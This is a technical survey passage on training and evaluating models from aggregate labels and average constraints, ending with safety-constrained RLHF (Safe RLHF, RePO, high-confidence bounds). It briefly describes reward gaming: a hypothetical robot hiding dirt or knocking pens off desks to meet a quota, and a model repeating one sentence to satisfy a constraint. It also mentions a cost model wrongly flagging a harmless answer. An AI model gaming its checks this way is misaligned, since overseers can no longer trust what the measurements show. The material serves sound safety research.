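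King (1999) replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* that the review raised interesting issues but also contained misrepresentations. In their *Rejoinder to King* (2009), Freedman and colleagues accepted that his method works when its assumptions hold. Their main objection was that its diagnostics don't distinguish the data sets where it works from those where it fails. This problem matters more than the method's average accuracy, because people use ecological inference when they have no answers to check the results against.

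*Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008) agrees that statistical tests can't confirm the assumptions, but argues that rejecting all such methods would be premature because one can still bound the possible error.

### When totals are enough to estimate a rate

Recent work states more precisely what has to be true. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, call their main condition "coarsening at random":

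E[B | Z, X, N] = E[B | Z]

Here B is each group's rate of support in an area, X is the area's composition, N is its population and Z is other known facts about it, such as income or region. Among areas with the same Z, the expected rates must not depend on composition or population. Without any Z, the condition would require white voters in Seattle to have the same expected preferences as white voters in a heavily Republican rural county.

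If the condition holds, the totals identify each group's overall rate. An area's expected result is then linear in its composition, with coefficients that can depend on Z. To estimate these rates, one can fit this relationship, predict the result for imaginary areas that contain only one group, and average the predictions. Each group's rate within a single area remains uncertain however much data one collects, and the method doesn't estimate how any individual voted.

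Including more facts in Z makes the condition more plausible but can leave too little variation to learn from. In the Wallace example, Kuriwaki and McCartan consider comparing only counties where a similar share of the population was enslaved in 1860. Such counties also have similar Black populations today, so the estimates would be very unstable. Similarly, in machine learning, richer features make it more plausible that an instance's label doesn't depend on its bag, but they also make it easier for the model to identify the bag.

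Violating the condition in even one precinct can cause large errors. In a simulation with 20 precincts that satisfied it, Kuriwaki and McCartan estimated one group's support for a candidate at 50.9%, when the true value was 50.8%. They then added one unusual precinct, where this group made up 90% of voters and supported the candidate unanimously. The true value rose only to 53%, but the ordinary regression estimate was now off by more than 40 percentage points. Including a variable that marked the precinct as different brought the estimate back to 51%.

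On real data where the truth was known, all of the tested methods tended to exaggerate racial polarization. One reason was that Black voters in neighbourhoods with larger Black populations had too much influence on the estimate for Black voters overall. The methods also underestimated how many people split their vote between parties.

McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a test of their condition, but it has limited power, so they mainly recommend calculating how much the estimate would change if the condition were false. The candidate with 10% in every precinct shows why a test can miss a violation, since the totals lie exactly on a straight line under both explanations, but only one of them satisfies the condition.

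### Training on the laws of physics

Constraints can also come from physical laws rather than totals. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) trained networks to locate objects in video without labeled positions. In the first experiment, people threw a pillow across the camera's view, and the network predicted the pillow's height separately for each frame. Under gravity, the heights over time must form a parabola with a known curvature, so training penalized the distance between five consecutive predictions and the best-fitting parabola with that curvature.

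This worked with only 602 images. On new images, the predictions had a correlation of 90.1% with the true heights, against 94.5% for a network trained on labels. A network that gave the same answer for every frame would have violated the constraint, because a constant height doesn't curve. The constraint leaves only the zero point undetermined, since adding the same number to every height gives an equally good parabola.

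The second experiment used people walking at a roughly constant speed, and the constraint required their predicted positions to lie on a straight line over time. Here a constant answer does satisfy the constraint, because it describes a person moving at a speed of zero. Stewart and Ermon found that the network always converged to that answer unless they prevented it, so they added a reward for positions that vary within a sequence and a penalty for positions outside the range from 0 to 10. The predictions then had a 95.4% correlation with the true positions, after separate rescaling for each video.

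The extra terms still don't rule out swapping left and right. If the network replaces every position y with 10 − y, the positions remain on a straight line, vary just as much and stay in the same range, so the training objective is unchanged.

The third experiment used images of up to four video-game characters. Mario appeared in every image that contained Peach, but could also appear without her. Two networks had to learn to detect Peach and Mario from this rule alone. Reporting both characters in every image satisfies the rule, so Stewart and Ermon added three terms to the training loss. One rewarded giving the same answers when an image was flipped, and the other two rewarded answers that varied between images. Training failed if they removed any of the three.

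These terms still allowed another wrong solution. The Mario network could be right whenever Peach was present and wrong whenever she was absent. It would then mark Mario as present in images with neither character and miss him when he appeared alone, but "Peach implies Mario" would still hold in every image. Stewart and Ermon excluded this solution by making each network base its output on one small region of the image, since a single region can't show that both characters are absent. The networks' outputs on the test images were then correct.

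The wrong solution swaps images that contain Mario without Peach with images that contain neither. If one kind were known to be much more common than the other, the swap would change the predicted shares, and a constraint on those shares would rule it out.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers now study this kind of failure in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with fixed logical rules. The network recognizes concepts in the input, such as the digits in an image, and the rules calculate the final answer from them. The training data usually labels only the final answer, not the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes how such systems can reach high accuracy through reasoning shortcuts, solutions in which the concepts don't mean what the designers intended.

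Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from 0 to 3 using pairs of images labeled only with their sums. If the training pairs are always 0 with 3 or 1 with 2, every sum is 3. A network that reads each 1 as a 2 and each 2 as a 1 gets all these sums right, but it will answer 4 if it is later given two 1s.

There are 256 ways to assign the four digits values from 0 to 3, and 16 of them give the right sum for every training pair. Adding examples of 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 1 = 1 would leave only the correct assignment. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with four digits and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, meaning that some concepts can be swapped without violating any constraint.

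These are hard rules rather than averages, so a sum that is too high can't offset one that is too low, whereas safe answers can offset unsafe ones in an average over a language model's answers. But mistakes can still cancel within a pair, and a model that consistently swaps concepts can satisfy every rule.

Better optimization won't remove a shortcut that already has the lowest possible loss. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) connects shortcuts to the optima of the loss in this way and discusses the limits of two natural remedies. One is to require that the network can reconstruct the input from its concepts. In the addition example, this would exclude readings that give two digits the same value. It would still leave 8 of the 16, because a network that always calls a 1 a "2" has enough information to draw the 1.

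The other remedy is to label some of the concepts. This can be expensive, and the introductory paper *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts. But a few labels can be very effective if the network already places similar inputs close together. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses labelled examples as reference points, called prototypes, for each concept. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for recognizing concepts rose from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on a task called Kand-Logic.

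## Checking individual predictions when few labels exist

A classifier trained on totals can predict new totals well and still be wrong about individual instances. For example, the filter that only recognizes the first mailbox's footer would also match next month's totals, as long as the two mailboxes still hold 80% and 20% spam. Yu and colleagues proved that, with enough bags, a classifier that matches the label shares in its training bags also predicts the shares in new bags well. They needed further assumptions to show that it labels individual instances well.

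Bag scores can also make a good classifier look bad. In one experiment in *Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels* (2024), accuracy was 21.3% on large bags but 96.4% on single test instances. One wrong prediction can make a bag's total wrong, and a large bag contains more predictions that could be wrong.

Individual predictions therefore need checks of their own. It makes sense to start with those that need no labels.

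### Inspecting the predictions

Listing the probabilities within each bag takes a few minutes and shows whether the model has learned the flat solution, in which every instance gets nearly the same prediction. Flat predictions aren't always wrong, because some events, such as purchases after a click, are hard to predict from the available data.

Counting how often the model predicts each class can also reveal problems. In the blood-cell test by Ma and colleagues, GeneralUPM classified 66.3% of the cells correctly, but its accuracy on each of the 13 cell types averaged only 14.2%. A network that recognized two types perfectly and missed the other eleven would average 15.4%. Counting GeneralUPM's predictions for each type would probably have exposed the problem.

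The next check is how much the predictions depend on the group, measured by the share of their variance that lies between groups. For the footer filter, all the variance lies between the mailboxes. For a filter that classifies every message correctly, the share is 36% (0.3² = 0.09 out of a total of 0.25). If the share is close to 100%, one can delete suspicious features from some messages and see whether the predictions change. Deleting the footer would lower the footer filter's prediction from 0.8 to 0.2.

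Finally, one can train the model several times from different random starting points and compare the runs' predictions, which doesn't require labels. In the blood-cell test, the accuracy of proportion matching had a standard deviation of 13.1 percentage points over three runs, against 0.6 for moment matching. With two classes, one of two runs must be wrong wherever they disagree. If they disagree on 20 of 100 messages, they make at least 20 mistakes between them, so at least one run makes 10 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both runs may rely on the footer.

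### Labelling a random sample

Measuring the error rate requires some labelled instances. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) proves that the share of correct predictions in a labelled sample equals the true accuracy on average and approaches it as the sample grows. The sample has to be random, so the person labelling it can't skip difficult cases. The table shows the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

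| Random labels | If the true accuracy is 90% | If it is 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ± 9 | ± 15 |
| 100 | ± 6 | ± 10 |
| 400 | ± 3 | ± 5 |
| 1,000 | ± 2 | ± 3 |

A hundred labels are more than enough to distinguish a filter that is right 90% of the time from one that flags the right number of messages but picks them at random. The first will usually score between 84% and 96% on those labels. The second is right 58% of the time, and its chance of scoring 84% or more is below one in a million.

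A small random sample of labels is not enough to compare two good filters. Suppose one is right on 90% of messages and the other on 92%, and they disagree on 6%. Measuring the difference to within 2 points takes about 570 random labels. Labeling only the messages on which the filters disagree takes far fewer, because exactly one filter is right on each. The better filter should be right on two thirds of these messages, and 100 labels measure that share to within about 9 points, which is enough to distinguish it from one half. However, these labels can't be used to estimate either filter's overall accuracy. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) belongs to a line of research on choosing which examples to label in this way, to find the best model with as few labels as possible.

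Choosing a model with the audit labels also inflates its measured accuracy. If 20 filters are all 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 95% on the same 100 messages. A fair estimate for the chosen filter requires new labels.

Rare classes are harder to check because a random sample contains few examples of them. Estimating the share of diseased scans that a network finds, to within 10 percentage points, can take about 100 diseased scans. If 1% of a hospital's scans show the disease, getting that many means labeling about 10,000 random scans.

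A reliable count of positive cases can save most of the work of checking predictions. Suppose a hospital knows that exactly 100 of 10,000 scans show a disease, and a neural network flags 100 scans. If a doctor reads only the flagged scans and confirms 60 of them, the network must have missed the other 40 cases.

### Testing averages on new subgroups

Some totals are more useful for checking a model than for training it. Suppose half the messages in the first mailbox contain a link, and 96% of those are spam. The footer filter matches the mailbox's total of 80% spam, but it also predicts 80% for the messages with links, which is 16 points too low. Subgroups work best for this check if they cut across the training bags and depend on something the model may have ignored. A model that passes may still make errors that cancel out within each subgroup.

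If no further totals exist, they can be estimated from labels. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) compares ways of correcting a classifier's averages for groups of documents. One of them, prediction-powered inference, takes the classifier's average for the whole group and adds the average difference, label minus prediction, on the group's labelled documents. Suppose a classifier puts 40% of a group's documents in some class. Among the labelled ones, it puts 44% in that class, but people put 36% there. The difference is −8 points, so the corrected share is 32%.

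This correction needs labelled documents from every group, because a classifier may err differently in each. It also fixes only the average, not the individual predictions.

### Tuning a model with bags alone

People normally choose training settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the parameter penalty, by trying several values and keeping those that give the fewest mistakes on labelled validation data. Researchers studying learning without full labels often do the same, although people who use their methods won't have such data. In the blood-cell test, Ma and colleagues picked the version of each network with the highest F1 score on the test labels.

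*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) criticizes this practice in tasks where the only labelled examples are positive. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025) criticizes it in tasks where each instance comes with several candidate labels. Both propose validating with the same kind of incomplete labels used in training.

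For label proportions, one can hold back whole bags or part of every bag. Holding back whole bags tests whether the classifier works on new groups. For example, a third mailbox without the footer would expose the footer filter. But with only five bags, holding one back removes a fifth of the known totals from training.

Splitting every bag keeps all the groups in training, but the footer filter would pass this test because the footer appears in both parts. The known share is also for the whole bag, and the share in each part can differ. In a bag of 100 messages with 30% spam, the share in a random half typically differs from 30% by 4 or 5 points, but in bags of thousands the difference is negligible.

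Franco, Crovella and Comarela (2023), in *Dependence and Model Selection in LLP*, argued that the right choice depends on how the bags came about. Their work distinguishes four variants of the problem:

| Variant | What the bag depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Neither the input nor the label | A program assigns messages to mailboxes at random |
| Simple | Only the label | Mailboxes differ in their share of spam, but spam looks the same in all of them, and so does legitimate mail |
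| Intermediate | Only the input | A program sorts messages by their words |
| Hard | Both | "Free" suggests spam in most mailboxes but not in a gym's |

Franco, Comarela and Crovella (2023) then tested all four variants in *Evaluating LLP Methods*. They made 72 data sets from census records and grey-scale photographs, keeping the bag sizes and label shares as similar as possible across variants. They tuned five algorithms in four ways, one with whole held-out bags and three with split bags, and trained 43,200 models.

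Proportion matching with a neural network did best on the photographs, while versions of the mean map did best on the census records. The best tuning method also varied with the data and the variant. Franco and colleagues noted that most earlier studies had assigned instances to bags at random, which generally produces only the two easiest variants. Their data sets had five or ten bags with thousands of instances each, so the results may not apply to data sets with many small bags.

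Users also have to work out which variant they have. If a classifier can predict an instance's bag from its features, the bags aren't random. But telling the other three variants apart generally requires individual labels.

*Learning from Label Proportions with Consistency Regularization* (2019) compared four bag-level validation scores with the error on single test images, and recommends the "hard L1 error" for tasks with several classes. This score assigns each instance to its most probable class, then adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and known shares. If the known share of spam is 30%, the flat filter that gives every message a 0.3 chance of being spam flags nothing. It therefore misses the spam and non-spam shares by 0.3 each, for a hard error of 0.6. The comparison used fully trained networks, so the paper advises against using the score to decide when to stop training.

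If the bags are random, one can instead compute the corrected bag losses on held-out bags, since these estimate the individual loss directly.

A few labels may still be the better basis for tuning, even if some are wrong. *crowd-hpo* (2025) tested this on 35 data sets with labels from error-prone annotators. Tuning with the true labels was most reliable, but tuning with the annotators' labels was only slightly worse, and default settings consistently did poorly.

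Choosing a model with a very small validation set can give worse results than choosing one without labels. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), validation with 40 noisy labels chose worse models than a criterion based on the consensus of 19 models. However, those models had learned from individual labels. Models trained on the same totals are more likely to share a mistake, and the criterion would then favour models that make it. *AgentSSL* (2026) describes choosing a model without a large labelled validation set as an open challenge.

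### Abstaining where the models disagree

A system can consider every candidate model that fits the training data and answer only when they all agree. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) call this the unanimity principle in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. If the training data contain no errors and the true rule is one of the candidate models, the true rule also fits the data, so any unanimous answer must be correct.

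The task was to translate questions about US geography into database terms. A training example gives the words of a question and the terms of its translation, but not which word produced which term. Similarly, a bag's total does not show how much each item contributed. Combining examples can supply the missing information. Given translations for "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", subtracting the second from the first and adding the third gives the translation for "area of Ohio".

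The models that fit the examples are the solutions to a set of linear equations. There may be infinitely many, but comparing two suitably random ones is enough to check whether they all give the same answer to a question. If they don't, the two will give different answers with probability 1.

With 600 training questions, the system made no mistakes on the 280 test questions, even though real language doesn't fully satisfy its assumptions. It found 70% of the database terms and produced complete translations for 59% of the questions. The best ordinary system at the time answered far more questions, with 91.1% precision and recall. In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016) argue for giving no answer over accepting a small error rate, because adversaries can steer a system toward the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

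With a flexible filter and only one total for 100 messages, this method would abstain on every message, because either label for a given message is consistent with the total. Each additional bag (a group of messages with a known total) can rule out some models and let the method label more messages.

Khani and colleagues allow for errors in the training data by accepting models that miss some of the training answers. More models then fit, so fewer answers are unanimous. In the linear version, even a little tolerance rules out exact agreement on any input. If agreement were required only on the label instead of the exact number, two random models would no longer represent all the others. Two neural networks trained from different starting points don't represent all the others either.

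### Estimating accuracy from three independent views

Agreement between classifiers can also give an estimate of their accuracy. Suppose one filter reads only the sender's address, another only the subject line and a third only the body of the message. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be their accuracies, and suppose each is equally accurate on spam and legitimate mail. If their mistakes are independent, the first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement A₁₂ satisfies

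2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar equations, and together they yield

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If the rates of agreement are 74%, 66% and 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 or −0.8, and the first filter is either 90% or 10% accurate. This calculation needs no labels, but we can't tell from the agreement rates which accuracy is correct, because swapping "spam" and "legitimate" in every filter's output would leave those rates unchanged.

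*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends this idea to more classes and to losses such as the log loss. The input must split into three parts, called views, that are independent of each other once the label is known. The loss must also split into one term per view, plus a term that doesn't involve the label. The method then uses averages over pairs and triples of views to recover the average loss and the class shares, but it can't tell which class is which. It chooses the assignment of class names with the lowest loss, which is correct only if the model is at least roughly aligned with the true classes. A known total can help rule out wrong assignments. For example, if 30% of the messages are spam, an assignment that implies 70% must be wrong.

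The estimate needs more data when a class is rare or a view is only weakly related to the label. In one test, the estimate accurately tracked a digit classifier's loss as the images became more distorted. But Steinhardt and Liang built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so the views were independent by design. They call independence the most restrictive assumption in their method. E-mail probably violates it, because a spam campaign often reuses the same addresses, subjects and text. In the extreme case, three filters that all rely on the footer always agree, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 100% regardless of its true value.

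### Using labels for training or for checking

A model usually does better on labels it was trained on, so a label used for training can't also be used to test the final model fairly. Forty randomly chosen labels are enough for a rough check. If a filter must get at least 31 of them right to pass, one that is 58% accurate has about a 1% chance of passing, and one that is 90% accurate has about a 1% chance of failing.

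If the model fails this check, the labels are more useful for training, especially when they determine something the totals don't. With the handwritten digits, one label per concept was enough for the network to learn which concept was which. Labels are also most informative where models that fit the totals disagree. When Khani and colleagues requested only translations that earlier examples didn't already determine, they needed half as many to answer the same share of questions. Checking the retrained model then requires a new random sample.

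*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) compares a model trained on cheap, unreliable labels with one trained only on the validation labels, and with one trained on the cheap labels first and the validation labels afterwards. The first comparison can also be used to check a filter trained on totals. If 100 labels alone train an equally good filter, the totals have added nothing.

If the model passes the rough check, further labels are better used for training when a few points of accuracy wouldn't change how people use it. When they would, as with the hospital's scans, the labels are better kept for checking. Cross-validation is a compromise that uses every label for both. With 100 labels, one trains five models, each on a different 80, and tests each on the remaining 20. The result describes those five models, which have had slightly less training than the final one.

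## Average constraints on language models

A person can quickly label a hundred random e-mails for a sorting task, but judging one piece of work by an AI agent can take hours. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The real goal might be an office that users would be happy with after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by hiding the dirt.

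Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight. They mainly proposed revealing the true reward for only a small fraction of the robot's attempts and letting it learn which easily obtained signals predict that reward. They also suggested giving a system aggregate information about its decisions, and named generalized expectation criteria as an existing method.

They mentioned two obstacles to using such methods for agents: feedback is more interactive, and the data may not be independent draws from one fixed distribution. They didn't elaborate, but each could undermine an average.

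Suppose the robot should throw away rubbish but put aside anything somebody might have lost, and the office manager knows that 10% of the things on the floor are lost belongings. Unlike a spam filter, which can't change how many of its 100 messages are spam, the robot can change what it finds later. It could knock pens off desks and put them aside until it had put aside 10% of the things it found, while throwing away every lost phone. The robot can also make the manager's figure out of date, for instance if it leads people to be more careful about what they drop.

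An average is less informative when the decisions are dependent. For 100 independent decisions with a true rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the robot cleans ten rooms and treats all ten objects in each room the same way, those 100 decisions provide only as much information as ten independent ones, and the standard error is 9.5 points.

A language model that answers separate prompts avoids much of this difficulty, because its answer to one prompt doesn't change the next one.

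### Half of the biographies about women

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and therefore to every complete text. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, put expectation constraints on these texts. One feature is 1 if a text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise, and its target average is 0.5. Another is 1 if a text is about sport and 0 otherwise. A target of 1.0 makes this constraint a hard rule, because the average can only be 1 if every text is about sport.

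Reinforcement learning usually scores each text separately, which doesn't suit the first goal, because the share of biographies about women is a property of a set of texts. Khalifa and colleagues instead projected the original model onto the constraints, as in posterior regularization, by weighting each text by exp(λφ). They then used the result as a target distribution for training. Their original model was a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Raising that share to 50% multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so λ is about 2.5.

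Training has two stages.

1. The program draws many texts from the original model and weights each one by exp(λφ). It adjusts λ until the weighted average is close to the target.
2. The formula gives only the relative probabilities of complete texts, while a language model has to write word by word. The program therefore trains a copy of the original model to imitate the target distribution. It draws texts from a sampling model, which at first is the original, and raises the copy's log probability of each text in proportion to the text's target weight divided by its probability under the sampling model. At first, a biography of a woman counts 12.5 times as much as any other. Whenever the copy gets closer to the target than the sampling model is, it becomes the new sampling model.

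Staying close to the original model rules out some absurd ways of meeting a constraint. In one test, every text had to be "very positive". A reinforcement learning method that used the target weights as its reward met this constraint by producing the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. A method that balanced the reward against a KL penalty produced that sentence 4,418 times.

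The table gives the main results for the biographies, in rounded percentages.

| Test | Constrained share | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint | Women | 50 | 7 | 36 |
| Four professions | Science | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Four professions | Art | 40 | 10 | 32 |
| Four professions | Business | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Four professions | Sports | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Scientists only | Science | 100 | 1 | 75 |
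| Scientists only | Women | 50 | 7 | 29 |

The model came close to the targets that required a decrease but fell well short of those that required a large increase. Part of the shortfall may come from the first stage, where the search for λ stopped once the squared gap was below 0.01. For a single constraint, that allows a miss of almost 10 percentage points. The copy also imitates the target imperfectly.

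Even a model that matches the target average exactly can be unbalanced within groups. Suppose the original model writes about women in 2% of its biographies of athletes and 20% of its biographies of artists. Multiplying the odds by 12.5 in both groups raises these shares to 20% and 76%. Women could then be the subjects of exactly half the biographies overall but still be a small minority of the athletes and a large majority of the artists. Correcting this would take a separate constraint for each profession.

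GPT-2 is an old model, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. *Controlling Conditional Language Models with Distributional Policy Gradients*, by Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, applies the approach to models that respond to an input. Common faults in these models include invented facts in summaries and code in the wrong format. More recent work with average constraints has mostly been about safety.

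### A limit on average harm

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to get high rewards. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. For example, the most complete answer to a question about committing a crime is also the most harmful.

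In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety marks trained a cost model C, which should give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

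Their original goal was to maximize the average reward subject to

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y.

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

The number d is a safety margin set in advance. Training then maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost. λ again rises while the average cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it, so training concentrates on helpfulness once the model meets the limit.

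Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that with a KL penalty of weight β, this problem has the same kind of solution as the biographies example, with (R − λC)/β as the exponent instead of λφ. They therefore find λ first, from stored answers and their scores, and then train the language model only once. Dai and colleagues' method keeps updating both λ and the language model during training, which can make training unstable.

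The average constraint worked well in Dai and colleagues' own tests. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to 53% of their test prompts. After three rounds of training, it gave harmful answers to 2.5%, and human judges also found its answers more helpful. The constraint doesn't account for all of this improvement, because before the second and third rounds the researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

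The cost model also made errors. The version trained on data from all three rounds classified only 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. A constraint on the average of the model's scores can be no more reliable than the scores themselves.

### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

Suppose that each refusal has a cost of −12 and each harmful answer has a cost of +8. If 60 of 100 answers are harmful and the other 40 are refusals, the total is 60 × 8 − 40 × 12 = 0, and the model meets a limit of zero. A margin of d = 6 would allow at most 30 harmful answers.

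More emphatic refusals make this worse. If their cost falls to −20 and there is no margin, up to 71 of the 100 answers can be harmful. The difference between −12 and −20 probably means little to anyone reading the refusals, since both are safe, but it allows 11 more harmful answers.

Negative scores make this possible. If a harmful answer scored 1 and a safe one scored 0, the average would be the share of harmful answers, and a limit of 0.02 would allow at most 2% of answers to be harmful. The model could still give harmful answers to the prompts that matter most, but extra caution on other prompts couldn't offset additional harm.

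In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) called this effect "safety compensation" and looked for it in training. They selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. As expected, further training with the average constraint didn't make the model safer, since λ doesn't rise when the average is already low enough. In repeated runs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end.

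Peng and colleagues chose the prompts to produce this situation, so the experiment shows that offsetting can stop progress on safety but doesn't show how often it does. Their results on an ordinary test set are better evidence of how often this happens. They trained a version of Llama 3.2-3B with the average constraint, and its average cost was −6.9, well below zero, but the same cost model still rated 23% of its answers unsafe.

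### Penalizing each unsafe answer

Their remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces C with max(C, 0). Every safe answer then counts as zero, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. For two answers with C values of −10 and 5, the ordinary average is −2.5, which meets the limit. The rectified average is 2.5, and it can reach zero only if the second answer becomes safe.

In each training step, the program divides the answers into safe and unsafe ones. It improves only helpfulness for the safe answers, and a mixture of helpfulness and safety for the unsafe ones, with safety given λ times the weight of helpfulness. The rectified average is never negative, so λ can only rise. Peng and colleagues therefore capped it at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama.

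The table compares the two kinds of constraint. The last two columns give the percentage of safe answers, first according to the cost model and then according to GPT-4o.

| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | Average constraint | −12.5 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
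| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.5 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Average constraint | −6.9 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

For Alpaca, the two trained models have almost the same average cost, but 9.4% of answers are unsafe with the average constraint and 3.9% with RePO. Judging by the reward model's scores, RePO didn't achieve this through refusals, since average helpfulness rose slightly with RePO for both starting models, while it fell with the average constraint.

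The comparison is not perfectly controlled. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues used the model that Dai and colleagues had released instead of training their own. For Llama, they trained both versions themselves but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. Some of the difference may come from these details.

The results in the cost model column also look better than they should, because the same cost model supplied the training signal. GPT-4o rated 28% of the better RePO model's answers unsafe, though it judged mostly different prompts, many of them written to provoke harmful answers. Removing the offsetting clearly helped, but it couldn't correct errors in the cost model or guarantee safe answers to new kinds of prompt.

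### Is a limit on single answers too brittle?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept the constraint on the average. They argue that enforcing safety on each sample would require a worst-case limit over all possible answers, and that optimizing against the largest violation is brittle. They make this argument in one sentence and report no experiment to support it in that discussion.

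A language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so some harmful answer always remains possible, and training against the single worst case would depend heavily on which answers the program happened to sample. This is a reasonable objection to the strict rule that Dai and colleagues started from. It applies less well to RePO, which averages the violations in a batch, so an unlucky sample has a limited effect.

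Pandit and colleagues also use max(·, 0), but they apply it after averaging. For the answers with costs of −10 and 5, their penalty would be max(−2.5, 0) = 0, so it would not penalize the unsafe answer. Their penalty has a fixed weight, so they don't have to keep adjusting λ. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10, for example, a weight of 1,000 ensures that the best solution exceeds the cost limit by at most 0.01. In practice they use a smaller weight, which gives a looser guarantee.

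Offsetting matters less in their method than this example suggests, because their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1. If the average score is limited to 0.1, at most 20% of answers can score 0.5 or higher, however safe the others are.

Their more important criticism is that the cost model in *Safe RLHF* learns partly from comparisons, which push the less safe of two answers toward a higher cost even if both are harmless. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the chatbot replies that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The older cost model rated this answer unsafe, apparently because of the words it contained. Their own model, which learned only from safety labels, rated it safe. They report that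 their model agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time.

If the scores are wrong in this way, penalizing each answer separately can teach the chatbot to avoid harmless answers about locks. With an average constraint, such errors can partly cancel out.

### Testing the average with high confidence

Even the average itself is uncertain, because researchers can measure it only on a sample of prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a final test. They set some prompts aside, train the model on the rest and then calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost from the held-out prompts:

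upper bound = sample mean + t · (standard deviation) / √m

Here m is the number of held-out prompts and t depends on the chosen risk of error. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns no model, and the developer might keep using the old one. To make the model more likely to pass, training uses a stricter constraint that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

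Suppose the accepted risk is 10% and the costs have a standard deviation of 10. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the bound is about 0.2 above the sample mean, so a model with a mean of −0.3 passes and one with a mean of −0.1 fails. With 100 prompts the margin grows to about 1.3.

In 30 trials with a small model and an accepted risk of 10%, the procedure never returned a model whose average cost was above the limit. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only 4%. In a separate comparison at five different limits, the new method met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each result comes from a single trial.

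The test accounts for uncertainty about the average, but it still lets low-cost answers offset unsafe ones. If half of a model's answers have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5, the mean is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound is about −2.35, so the model passes easily even though half of its answers are unsafe. The stricter training constraint discourages such a wide spread of costs but doesn't forbid it.

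The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The paper warns that harmful requests rare in training may become more common, or people may rephrase them to evade detection. Both obstacles from 2016 therefore apply here too, since users who learn which prompts a chatbot refuses will try different ones.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

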